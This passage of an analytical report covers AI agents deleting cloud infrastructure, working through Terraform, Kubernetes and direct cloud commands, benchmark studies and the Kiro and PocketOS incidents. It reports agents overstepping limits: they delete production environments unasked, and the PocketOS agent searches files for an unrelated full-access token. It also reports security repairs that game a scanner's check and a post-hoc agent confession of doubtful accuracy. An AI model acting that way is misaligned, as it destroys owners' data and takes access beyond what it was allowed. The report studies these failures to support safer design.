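| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RIVA never completed a task when it had to run three checks, because the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to test the same property and the agent kept trying until it ran out of steps.

With working tools, RIVA's improvement over the single agent seems to come more from requiring a second check than from dividing the job between two agents. When RIVA required only one check, its two agents did no better than the single agent. Abuzakuk and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the improvement to dividing the job. The harm from broken tools is harder to judge, because they barely affected the single agent's average and RIVA scored higher with them than with working ones.

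The agents had to detect, locate and explain faults in running services. The tasks didn't involve Terraform plans, and the experiment didn't measure deletions. Its results support checking an unexpected answer with a second, different command. The same check would also be sensible before deleting a resource that appears to be unused.

### When a successful plan is mistaken for a safe one

By default, `terraform plan` returns the same success code whether or not the plan includes deletions. The code means only that Terraform was able to create a plan. An agent that treats it as a passed test can go on to apply the plan without checking what it would delete.

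This mistake is easy to make when fixing security problems. The KICS rule mentioned earlier flags unencrypted databases as high severity, and an agent can clear the warning by adding `storage_encrypted = true`. The file then passes the scan and the plan runs without errors, but if the database already exists unencrypted, applying that plan replaces it.

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) examined whether security repairs written by models work as intended. The researchers gave three older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) Terraform files that Checkov, another security scanner, had flagged, and asked for a minimal fix. Some files contained a defect that the researchers had planted, and others came from real projects on GitHub. Each model returned 96 repairs, 288 in total.

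Gemini's repairs cleared the targeted warning in 83.3% of cases, but only 39.6% produced a working plan. People then reviewed the repairs whose plans could be compared with the originals. They judged all 23 repairs of planted defects sound, but found that 10 of the 14 real-world repairs cleared the warning without fixing the security problem. The same was true of 9 of 14 for GPT-4o and 8 of 14 for Claude.

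These figures are weak evidence about repairs in general. Nine of Gemini's ten unsound repairs concerned one Checkov rule, which the paper describes as a test for overly broad permissions, and the prompt didn't include the rule's purpose. When the researchers added supporting files so that more of the real-world projects could produce a plan, reviewers judged 28 of 31 repairs sound and three invalid. None of the repairs cleared the warning but left the problem in place.

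Alsaid and colleagues didn't measure unintended deletions either. They used made-up credentials, contacted no live cloud account and never ran an apply, so there were no running databases for a plan to replace. Under their criteria, a repair that turned on encryption would count as sound, even if applying it to an existing database would delete the data.

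## Deleting and recreating an environment as a repair

Nobody meant to delete a live resource in the DataTalks.Club case or the drift examples. An agent can also delete one on purpose to repair a system, expecting to replace it with a working copy. Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly did this in December 2025 to a production system behind AWS Cost Explorer. Deleting and recreating is a normal way to fix cloud systems, and under the right conditions it is the best way.

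### Why operators replace faulty components

A program that has run for weeks can develop faults such as a slow memory leak or a connection that never closes. Finding the cause might take an hour, while restarting the program clears the fault in seconds. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) credits research from 2004 with showing that many failures are temporary and that restarting the smallest failing part is enough to fix them. Kubernetes works this way when it automatically replaces a crashed container with a new copy from the same image, the packaged files that the container runs from.

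Immutable infrastructure applies the same idea to whole servers. To make an update, operators build a new image, start new servers from it and delete the old ones. They never log in to patch a running server. This keeps the servers alike, whereas fifty servers patched by hand for two years will differ in ways nobody wrote down. Undoing a bad update is also easy, because the previous image still exists.

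Replacement only fixes faults in the running copy. If the fault is in the image or the configuration, the new copy has it too. In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) show something similar with Kubernetes' autoscaler, which adds copies of a program when processor use rises. They gave one service in a test application a bad image that wasted processor time. In all five runs, the autoscaler increased the service to five copies, all running the bad image. The extra copies kept up with the traffic but didn't remove the fault.

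*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of serious incidents. Recreating a service from the same code and configuration generally wouldn't fix those bugs.

### What a safe rebuild requires

A rebuild is safe if the code describes the whole environment, the data is stored outside it, nothing depends on the old identity or address, and somebody has tested the rebuild. Any of these conditions can fail without a sign in the environment.

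In the small online shop example, a colleague opened a firewall port by hand during an outage last spring and typed the payment company's password directly into the web server. Neither change is in the configuration, so if an agent deletes and recreates the shop, the site will start normally but won't be able to take payments.

The data condition is easy to judge for the orders database and harder for the web server. Servers are supposed to be replaceable, but if customers upload product photos and the program saves them on the server's own disk, the photos disappear with it. Some data matters only for a while, such as a cache, which holds recently used results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. A cache refills by itself, but Habibi and Leon-Garcia still list a warm cache as a reason moving a running program to another machine may do harm, since users have to wait while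 the new cache fills.

A new server also gets a new identifier, and usually a new address. If the shop's supplier accepts connections only from the old address, the shop can no longer send it orders. The agent may not see this failure, because every check inside the rebuilt environment passes and the error appears in the supplier's logs.

Restarting a component affects the programs using it, even if it keeps the same name and address. Bindschaedler measured this in request records from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company whose applications consist of thousands of small services that call one another. Restarting one service typically affected 8 services. The worst 1% of restarts affected 59 or more, with a maximum of 177.

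If the configuration hasn't been tested since it built the shop two years ago, it may no longer work. The provider may have withdrawn an old image, or the account may have reached its limit on IP addresses. A Terraform plan often doesn't reveal such problems, so they appear only during the apply, after the old environment is gone.

Building the replacement first avoids much of that risk. In one ARBITER experiment, the controller had to move a copy of a program off an overloaded machine. It evicted the old copy only after a spare copy was ready and Kubernetes' disruption rules allowed one removal. This worked in all five runs. If the spare had never become ready, the old copy would have kept running, though slowly.

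### When a rebuild is worth the risk

Hidden contents can make deleting and recreating an environment much slower than repairing it. Suppose that diagnosing and repairing a fault takes 90 minutes, while deleting and recreating the environment takes 20. If the environment turns out to hold something that can't be rebuilt from the code, recovering it takes another 24 hours (1,440 minutes), about as long as the DataTalks.Club recovery took.

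If p is the chance that the environment holds such contents, the expected time lost by recreating it is 20 + 1,440p minutes. Recreating is better when this is less than 90 minutes, which requires p to be below 70 / 1,440, or about 4.9%.

| Chance of unrebuildable contents | Expected cost of recreating | Cost of repairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 4.9% | about 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
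| 10% | 164 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 25% | 380 minutes | 90 minutes |

Near the threshold, experience is a poor guide to which method is faster. If recreating has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, an agent that always recreates will on average finish 19 of 20 incidents in 20 minutes each and cause one disaster. The total is 1,840 minutes, slightly more than the 1,800 it would have spent on repairs. Anyone who watched only the first ten incidents would probably have concluded that recreating was much better.

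The threshold also assumes that the contents can be restored. If there is no backup, the owner has to value the loss some other way. An owner who would accept 30 days of downtime to avoid losing the contents should let the agent recreate the environment only if the chance of losing them is below about 0.16%.

The agent can also check before it deletes. Suppose a ten-minute check reliably shows whether the environment holds anything irreplaceable, and the agent repairs the environment if it does and recreates it if it doesn't. If the chance p of something irreplaceable being there is 10%, this averages 37 minutes, compared with 90 for always repairing and 164 for recreating without checking. With these figures, checking first has the lowest average whenever p is between about 0.7% and 86%. A real check will sometimes miss things, such as the photos on the web server's disk, but in the middle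 of that range checking first would keep its advantage unless the check were quite unreliable.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report of 19 February 2026, in which four people familiar with the matter said that a system used by AWS customers was down for 13 hours in mid-December. Engineers had allowed Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon posted an internal postmortem about an outage of AWS's cost-management features. The exact day of the outage isn't public, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives 15 December as an approximate date.

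Employees also described a second incident, which involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". AWS reportedly treated the tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. In both cases the engineers could make changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

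Amazon replied the next day. A spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had suffered an outage in December. In a public statement, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and wrote that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It described a brief interruption to Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, the separate geographic areas where it runs data centres. Computing, storage and databases continued to work, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

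Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" and that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before any action. In a statement to The Decoder, AWS said the outage was in one of its two regions in mainland China. This is consistent with the count of 39, though an outage in half of AWS's regions in a country sounds more serious.

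### What is disputed and what Amazon left out

| Point | Sources of the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A misconfigured role |
| Deletion | Described as Kiro's chosen repair | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A system used by customers | One service in one region |
| Second incident | An outage involving Amazon Q Developer | Claim that it affected AWS is "entirely false" |
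| Second person's approval | Not needed at the time | Mandatory peer review added afterwards |

The two sides disagree about the cause and about the second incident, but not clearly about the extent, since a single service in one region can still be a system that customers use.

Amazon and the Financial Times may disagree less about the second incident than it seems. Amazon told the newspaper that the incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then publicly denied that a second event had affected AWS. Both statements could be true if an internal system failed. Reports also differ on when the incident happened. Reuters writes that the newspaper put both outages in December, while The Decoder and Engadget say "recent months".

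TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon's public statement also doesn't mention the 13 hours or explain what the engineers had asked Kiro to do, whether anybody approved the deletion when Kiro asked, or which part of the recovery took so long. None of these accounts reports lost data. Nobody has confirmed how the 13 hours were spent, but if rebuilding took up most of them, deleting the environment was a poor choice even without data loss, because a rebuild that long is slower than most repairs.

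There are reasons to doubt both accounts. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and, according to Engadget, had set a goal of 80% weekly use inside the company, so it had reason to prefer an explanation that blamed permissions. The employees are anonymous, and outsiders can't check the postmortem they described.

A similar argument followed in March over other Amazon outages. According to Fortune (2026), two news organisations, CNBC and the Financial Times, saw internal documents that at first listed changes made with generative AI among the factors behind a run of incidents. CNBC reported that the reference was gone before the meeting about them. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI. It said the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. This doesn't settle what happened in December, but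 Amazon again described the problem as the size of the impact and said little about the action that started it.

### How a wide role and a bad repair can both be causes

If the reports are accurate, the outage required both a role that permitted the deletion and Kiro's decision to delete. With a narrower role, AWS would have refused Kiro's request. If Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the broad role would have gone unnoticed, as it presumably had until then. Either change would have prevented the outage, so deciding which factor to call the real cause is mostly a choice about what to fix.

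Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. Comparing agents with people requires knowing how often each would use that permission to delete an environment. As an invented example, suppose an engineer chooses to delete a production environment in one repair out of 10,000, and an agent in one out of 100. With the same misconfigured role, the agent would then cause a hundred times as many outages per repair. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no rates.

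The Decoder argues that Amazon's explanation of simple user error fits badly with its adding safeguards only after the incidents. This argument is weak because peer review also catches people's mistakes, so a company that believed the explanation would have good reason to introduce it.

### Which repairs agents choose in tests

SRE-Marathon, ARBITER and the microreboot study show how well agents match a repair to a fault, mostly when the agents pick from a short list of permitted actions. None of the three measures how often an agent with full access would choose to delete and recreate an environment.

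SRE-Marathon, which appeared in September 2026, is the hardest of the three. Tian and colleagues ran three test applications on Kubernetes and introduced about sixty faults into each over an hour, with around six active at a time. Every two minutes, the benchmark started the agent, gave it the full history of alerts and let it work for up to 110 seconds. The agent could restart a program, add copies, roll back to an earlier version, change a setting or patch the source code. It earned credit for grouping related alerts, finding the faulty service and fixing it.

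The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, with nearly all of its points coming from grouping and finding. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. When agents did act, they usually reached the right service but applied a remedy that didn't work. For example, the ReAct agent running on Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions, 44 of them on services whose faults it never repaired.

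One fault was a wrong image version, which the agent should have rolled back. Claude Code, running on other companies' models, found the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's rules rejected. It reached the rollback about two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

Runbook, a program that used no language model, had the second-best score, 33.5. It looked up each alert in a fixed table and restarted the affected program, added copies or rolled back. If an alert wasn't in the table, it restarted the program. Runbook scored well because it was good at grouping alerts and finding faults. Only 4 of its 179 actions reached a fault that was later repaired. Restarting without a diagnosis did little against these faults, many of which were in the code or configuration.

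The repair rates were low partly because most faults lasted only four to twelve minutes. In shorter runs with five faults that stayed until the end, ReAct repaired half of them, although those runs differed in several other ways. The researchers also chose cheaper models, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

No agent attempted a forbidden operation such as deleting a namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes cluster) and everything in it. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it sounds, because the agents' 19 tools didn't include one for deleting a namespace, and the researchers had turned off the shell in Codex and Claude Code, where an agent could have typed the command itself.

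ARBITER, from July 2026, tested an easier decision. Habibi and Leon-Garcia recorded ten situations in which a bad image had slowed a service down, and gave the records to three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7). Each model could choose one of four actions: add a copy of the program, give it more processor time, move it off its machine, or roll back the image. The models chose the rollback all 30 times, as a simple rule-based planner had already done. Each record named the image change and how long ago it had happened, so the task required little diagnosis.

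In an eleventh case, a program was slow because another program on the same machine was using up the processor, and the right repair was to move the slow program. An early version of the prompt left this action out of its written descriptions, although it was still in the machine-readable list of permitted actions. Once the researchers added the one-line description, all three models chose to move the program when given the same fault. An agent whose instructions describe how to recreate an environment, but not how to roll one back, may be similarly biased towards recreating it.

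### Four classes of action

The microreboot paper, from April 2026, approaches the problem from the other side, by restricting what an agent can ask for. Bindschaedler sorts actions by how the system can recover if one goes wrong:

| Class | Recovery | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | Run the action again | Restart a service |
| Reversible | Apply a known opposite | Add three copies, then remove three |
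| Compensatable | Carry out a prepared follow-up step | Divert traffic, then restore it |
| Irreversible | None | Delete a database table |

The agent can propose seven actions, all from the first three classes. A small program that the agent doesn't control checks each proposal before running it. The program blocks irreversible actions unless a human operator authorises them separately.

"Delete and recreate" can describe actions at the top or the bottom of the table. For a container with no data of its own, it means a restart, which is in the safest class. For an environment with a database, it includes an irreversible step, which recreating the database doesn't undo. An agent that has learned the phrase from the first case can apply it to the second without noticing that the action is now irreversible. Bindschaedler also warns that the classes describe recovery and don't guarantee safety,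 since a reversible action can do damage before anyone reverses it.

He tested the restriction by introducing faults into a small social-network application. An action counted as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. Agents with unrestricted command-line access caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents, while agents limited to the seven actions caused none in another 30. With so few incidents, the true rate for the restricted agents could still be as high as 12%. The agents also ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, so the 90% rate is probably a poor guide to current agents. And since harm here means slower or failing requests, the result doesn't show how many of the unrestricted agents deleted anything.

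The restriction costs some time. For services that Kubernetes restarts by itself in about 10 seconds, going through the agents took about 23.

### Whether training explains the preference

Amazon's statement gives no reason for Kiro's reported choice, and none of the three studies tests what might cause a preference for deletion. Several explanations are plausible, but all are hypotheses.

Agents may delete and recreate environments because they are trained in disposable ones. Tian and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks typically start from a clean system, introduce one fault and stop when the agent submits its answer. If training works the same way, an agent isn't penalised for deleting everything, because the next exercise starts from a fresh copy. The exercises may also reward a working service at the end without checking whether the old data survived. The models have presumably also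 read a lot of advice to replace servers instead of repairing them, much of it written for systems that meet the conditions above.

Agents may prefer rebuilding for reasons unrelated to training on operations work. An agent might weigh repair against rebuilding sensibly but not know that the environment contains something irreplaceable. Or it may turn to deletion after smaller steps fail, as the DataTalks.Club agent did when its one-by-one cleanup got stuck. The PocketOS agent also reportedly deleted a resource while trying to fix a problem.

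Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations. To test the effect of disposable environments, they could train two copies of a model on the same repairs, penalize only one for deleting data, and compare how often each deletes. SRE-Marathon already uses a similar penalty, halving the score for the whole run after a single attempt at a forbidden operation, and Tian and colleagues suggest that their measurements could be used for training. Testing whether the agent lacked information would take much less work. Researchers would leave the model unchanged and add a sentence to the prompt saying that the disk holds the only copy of the customers' files. If the agent then stops choosing deletion, it had lacked that fact, and adding it to the prompt would take much less work than retraining the model.

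## Kubernetes deletions and direct cloud commands

`kubectl delete` and the cloud providers' own commands normally show no plan, so an agent has to know beforehand what else they will delete along with the object it names. In April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request of this kind.

### How one Kubernetes deletion spreads

Suppose the small online shop now runs on Kubernetes, in a namespace called `shop`. It contains three copies of the web program and one copy of the orders database, which keeps its data on a disk rented from the cloud provider.

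The command `kubectl delete namespace shop` removes all of this. Kubernetes' *Share a Cluster with Namespaces* warns below the command that "This deletes everything under the namespace!" The same page suggests that an organisation can run development and production as two namespaces in one cluster. In that setup, the commands for deleting development and production differ only in the namespace name.

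Deleting an object can also delete the objects it owns. An operator who wants three copies of the web program declares a Deployment. Kubernetes then creates a ReplicaSet, which maintains the number of copies, and the ReplicaSet creates three pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, often a single container. Each pod has a reference to its owner, and Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* explains that deleting an owner also deletes its dependents unless the operator asks to keep them. By default, Kubernetes deletes the owner at once and the dependents later, in the background. An agent that lists the pods immediately afterwards may still see all three and conclude that they survived.

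A wrong owner reference can cause Kubernetes to delete an object without a delete command. An owner inside a namespace must be in the same namespace as the object it owns. If an agent edits an object and names an owner from a different namespace, Kubernetes treats that owner as missing and may delete the object after confirming that it has no other owner.

Operators can also add their own object types with a custom resource definition. A team might define a type called `BackupJob` and create 20 such objects in different namespaces. The definition doesn't belong to any namespace. According to the Kubernetes documentation, deleting the definition deletes every object of that type, and a recreated definition starts out empty.

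An agent could easily do this while reinstalling a faulty add-on. If the installation file includes the definition, running `kubectl delete -f` and then `kubectl apply -f` on it restores the type but not the 20 objects the team created. If a controller maintains infrastructure for each object, such as a database, it may delete that too.

### Deleting a pod and deleting its storage

If an agent deletes one of the shop's three web pods, a controller replaces it, as it would after a crash. A controller also replaces the database's pod if it is deleted, and the orders remain available because they are on a separate disk that the new pod can use.

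The pod gets its disk through a persistent volume claim, an object that requests storage. Kubernetes matches the claim to a persistent volume, the object that represents the disk. The volume's reclaim policy determines what happens to the disk when someone deletes the claim, as Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* explains. `Retain` keeps the disk and its contents until an administrator deals with them, while `Delete` removes both the volume and the provider's disk. Volumes that Kubernetes creates automatically for a claim use `Delete` unless an administrator has chosen otherwise.

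Databases usually run under a StatefulSet, a declaration for programs that need stable storage. Deleting a StatefulSet leaves its volumes in place, according to Kubernetes, but Kubernetes' *KEP-1847* describes an optional setting that deletes the claims too. For the orders database, the commands compare as follows:

| Command | What Kubernetes removes | Do the orders survive? |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl delete pod orders-0` | One pod, which a controller recreates | Yes |
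| `kubectl delete statefulset orders` | The declaration and its pod | Yes, unless the optional setting is on and the policy is `Delete` |
| `kubectl delete pvc data-orders-0` | The claim, once no pod uses it | Only under `Retain` |
| `kubectl delete namespace shop` | Everything above and the web program | Only under `Retain` |

Kubernetes doesn't remove a claim while a pod is using it. After the delete command, the claim's status changes to `Terminating` and the database keeps running. This prevents immediate data loss, but the data can still be lost long after the command. If a colleague stops the database for maintenance three hours later, Kubernetes finishes removing the claim, and under the `Delete` reclaim policy the disk is deleted too.

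An agent might also mistake the `Terminating` status for a fault. The protection is an entry in the claim's list of finalizers, which delay deletion until a condition is met. An agent that clears the list so the deletion can finish removes the protection.

Deleting a claim is sometimes part of the correct repair. If someone requests more space than the provider can supply, the recovery procedure in the Kubernetes documentation starts with changing the volume's policy to `Retain` and then deleting the claim. An agent that deleted the claim without first changing the policy could destroy the data.

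### A correct command on the wrong cluster

`kubectl delete namespace shop` doesn't name a cluster. `kubectl` takes the cluster from the current context, a saved combination of cluster, namespace and user in a configuration file, according to Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files*.

Suppose the shop has separate staging and production clusters, each with a namespace called `shop`. An agent is rebuilding staging, which is the current context. The operator opens a second terminal and runs `kubectl config use-context production` to look at an error. Both terminals read the same kubeconfig file by default, so the agent's next command goes to production. Its text is the same as it would be for staging, so an operator who had to approve it would see what they expected.

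Adding `--context staging` to the command avoids this, because the flag overrides the current context. Without the flag, the target can change even if nobody deliberately switches contexts. When an operator has listed several configuration files, `kubectl` merges them and uses the current context from the first file that sets one. Putting a new cluster's file at the front of the list can therefore redirect every later command run without `--context`.

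People make similar mistakes. *Kubernetes namespaces for beginners* describes how its writer once deleted the wrong namespace in production. The accounts of the DataTalks.Club, Cost Explorer and PocketOS deletions don't mention `kubectl`, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents delete the wrong namespace.

### What a direct cloud command leaves out

To delete a disk on AWS, an agent can run the example from AWS's *Use DeleteVolume with a CLI*:

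```
aws ec2 delete-volume --volume-id vol-049df61146c4d7901
```

If the command succeeds, it prints nothing.

The direct command deletes the disk without the Terraform edit and plan that a colleague could have reviewed. It also leaves the configuration unchanged, so the next Terraform plan shows a harmless-looking "1 to add" for a new, empty disk.

The identifier refers to one disk, so the command can't delete a whole environment the way `terraform destroy` can, and it doesn't depend on a state file that may be out of date. But `vol-049df61146c4d7901` doesn't show whether the disk belongs to production or staging. If the agent copies the wrong identifier from a listing, the command looks just as plausible, and a person can catch the mistake only by looking the identifier up.

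According to AWS, the command's `--dry-run` option only checks whether the caller has the required permissions, though an agent might mistake it for a preview. For an agent using an administrator's login, a successful dry run means that AWS would accept the deletion, but it doesn't show what is on the disk.

### Deleting a database, a volume or a whole project

Deleting a managed database on AWS requires more input. According to AWS, the caller has to name the database and choose whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups.

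AWS warns in *DeleteDBInstance* that automated backups are deleted with the database and can't be recovered, while manual snapshots remain. Nobody can cancel the deletion once it has begun. The warning about recovery is somewhat too strong, since AWS elsewhere tells customers to contact support immediately because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days, and DataTalks.Club did get its data back through AWS support.

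A command to delete a disk needs only the disk's identifier. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* explains that the website makes the user type "delete" to confirm, but its command-line example has no confirmation step. The page also explains that AWS won't delete a disk that is attached to a server. Detaching the disk takes one more command, so an agent whose request is refused may detach the disk and try again.

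A deleted disk may be recoverable. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced a feature that keeps deleted disks for a set period, but only if the customer has already created a rule that covers them. AWS charges the normal price for a disk while it is in the bin.

A project groups databases, disks and programs under one name, and some providers call a similar grouping a resource group. Deleting a project has the largest blast radius of the three because it also deletes everything inside. Railway, the hosting company PocketOS used, requires a person who deletes a project to confirm the request and then gives them 48 hours to undo it, according to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

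| Target | What can stop the deletion | What may be recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| AWS database | Deletion protection | Manual snapshots, retained backups, possibly a copy held by AWS |
| AWS disk | Being attached to a server | The disk, if a Recycle Bin rule covers it |
| Railway project | Confirmation, then a 48-hour delay | The whole project, if someone undoes the deletion in time |

The way a deletion is requested can matter more than the size of the target. Until late April 2026, Railway waited 48 hours before deleting a volume if the request came from the dashboard, but deleted it immediately if the request came through the API.

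### The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing. He says the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives the date as 24 April.

The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it came across a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway storage volume. Crane doesn't explain which credentials failed to match or how deleting storage could have fixed them.

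For this it needed an API token, a string of text that serves as a program's password. The agent looked for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. The agent then sent Railway a request containing this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
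```

The volume held the production database, but nothing in the instruction shows that. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains where the agent got the identifier. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the volume's backups were lost too. Crane says this took nine seconds.

He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at car-rental businesses to collect vehicles, and the businesses had no record of who they were.

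PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and email confirmations. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, though the payment service was still charging them.

The 30 hours in Crane's post is the time from the deletion to when he wrote it, not a measured outage. By then, Railway still hadn't been able to tell him whether it could recover the data, and his customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps.

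### How much data came back

Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", which would include the three months of reservations that Crane had described as gone. Crane posted before the recovery, so his post can't be used to check this claim. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* also reports the recovery and adds that the two companies were working to improve Railway's tools.

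"All their data" presumably means what the volume held when it was deleted. Any bookings that customers entered into the restored copy over the weekend would have been in a different database, and someone would have had to merge the two. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether this was necessary.

The two accounts of the backups can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Crane complains that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of a disaster. PocketOS therefore lost every recent backup it could restore by itself, but Railway still had a copy to restore from. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

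### What a narrower token would have prevented

Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it permits everything. Abdelwahab disagrees. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it. The token in Crane's file covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed.

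If the token had covered only staging, Railway should have refused to delete the production volume. But Crane needed the token to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service, so it had to cover production. A token restricted to the production environment would have worked, but as Abdelwahab describes these tokens, they limit where a program may act but not what it may do there, so this one could presumably have deleted that volume too. He mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. Crane was therefore wrong that Railway couldn't restrict a token to one environment, but he seems to be right that he couldn't have made one for domains alone.

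Crane's agent searched the files for another credential rather than using only those already active in its terminal. Giving such an agent a restricted role therefore won't help much if it can read a file that contains a token with full access.

The PocketOS agent used Railway's ordinary API, which deployment scripts also use. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* wrongly describes the access as coming through Railway's API for AI agents. Railway has a separate service for agents, based on MCP, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. Crane criticises that service at length, but the agent didn't use it.

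Abdelwahab recommends the MCP service as safer because it offers a fixed set of tools and issues short-lived tokens after the user logs in through a browser. He goes too far in claiming that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because it restricts only the requests that go through the service. An agent with a shell and an old token can still call the ordinary API, as this one did.

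Railway has changed that API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, including the deletion of backups. With that delay, Crane could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume's identifier, and hadn't read Railway's documentation. Crane presents this reply as a written confession and as "the agent on the record".

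A language model generates such a reply from the text it has been given. By then, the conversation presumably contained the project's rules, the deletion and Crane's question. Any capable model could write a sensible explanation from these, even if the agent had assumed nothing about staging when it sent the request. The Verge similarly advised readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

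Other evidence supports parts of the agent's reply. Railway confirms the request, and Crane confirms that nobody asked for a deletion and that the rules the reply mentions are consistent with Cursor's and his own. Only the reply itself supports the agent's claim that it guessed. That claim matters for preventing a repeat, because a clear production label might have stopped the agent if it believed the volume belonged to staging, but might have made no difference if it never considered the environment.

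In its reply, the agent also claims to have broken a rule that didn't cover what it did. The rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent reasonably argues that deleting a database is far worse than anything the rule mentions, but that doesn't mean it broke the rule. Crane nevertheless concludes that the agent admitted to violating every safety rule it was given.

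What the agent wrote and read before the deletion would be better evidence. A log could show whether it had listed the volumes and whether the listing identified this one as production. In the DataTalks.Club case, before running `terraform destroy`, the agent wrote that it would be "cleaner and simpler". That message is also generated text, but unlike an explanation written afterwards, it was in the model's context when it produced the command, so it could have influenced the choice.

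Crane's post doesn't include the earlier part of the session. Anyone who has the log could test how much the confession adds to it by removing the confession, giving the rest to a different model and asking why the agent deleted the volume. If that model also answers that the agent guessed the deletion would be limited to staging, the confession probably adds nothing to the log.

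## What experiments show about agents acting on the wrong target

In a test environment, researchers can rerun a task with a clearer instruction to see whether the agent deletes something else, which they can't do with a production deletion. Two groups ran such experiments in 2026 using ordinary, non-malicious requests. One group made the requests progressively vaguer, and the other counted the actions agents took beyond what users had asked for.

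### One job in 32 wordings

Ji and colleagues introduced UnderSpecBench in July 2026. It contains 69 routine operations jobs, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. Each comes from a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. The researchers worded each job in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts, without changing the environment or the correct action.

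One of the infrastructure jobs is to remove a stale lock from a Terraform workspace, a named copy of a project with its own state file. Terraform locks the state file while a run is changing it, and a run that crashes can leave the lock behind. These invented wordings show how the three variables work:

| Variable | Levels | One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of intent | 4 | "Remove the stale lock on `dev-web`." | "The lock on `dev-web` is in the way again." |
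| Certainty of target | 4 | "Remove the stale lock on `dev-web`." | "Remove the old lock." |
| Blast radius | 2 | "It's my own test workspace." | "Every team deploys from it." |

The wordings that state intent less clearly also hint at a production environment, so an agent that holds back could be reacting to either the unclear intent or the hint.

A program scores each test by comparing the environment before and after. The test is a safe success if the agent removed the lock on `dev-web` and changed nothing else. Removing the lock on `dev-api` counts as acting on the wrong target, and clearing every lock in the project counts as excessive scope. One of those locks might protect a production Terraform run that is still in progress, and without it a second run could write to the same state file and make it inaccurate.

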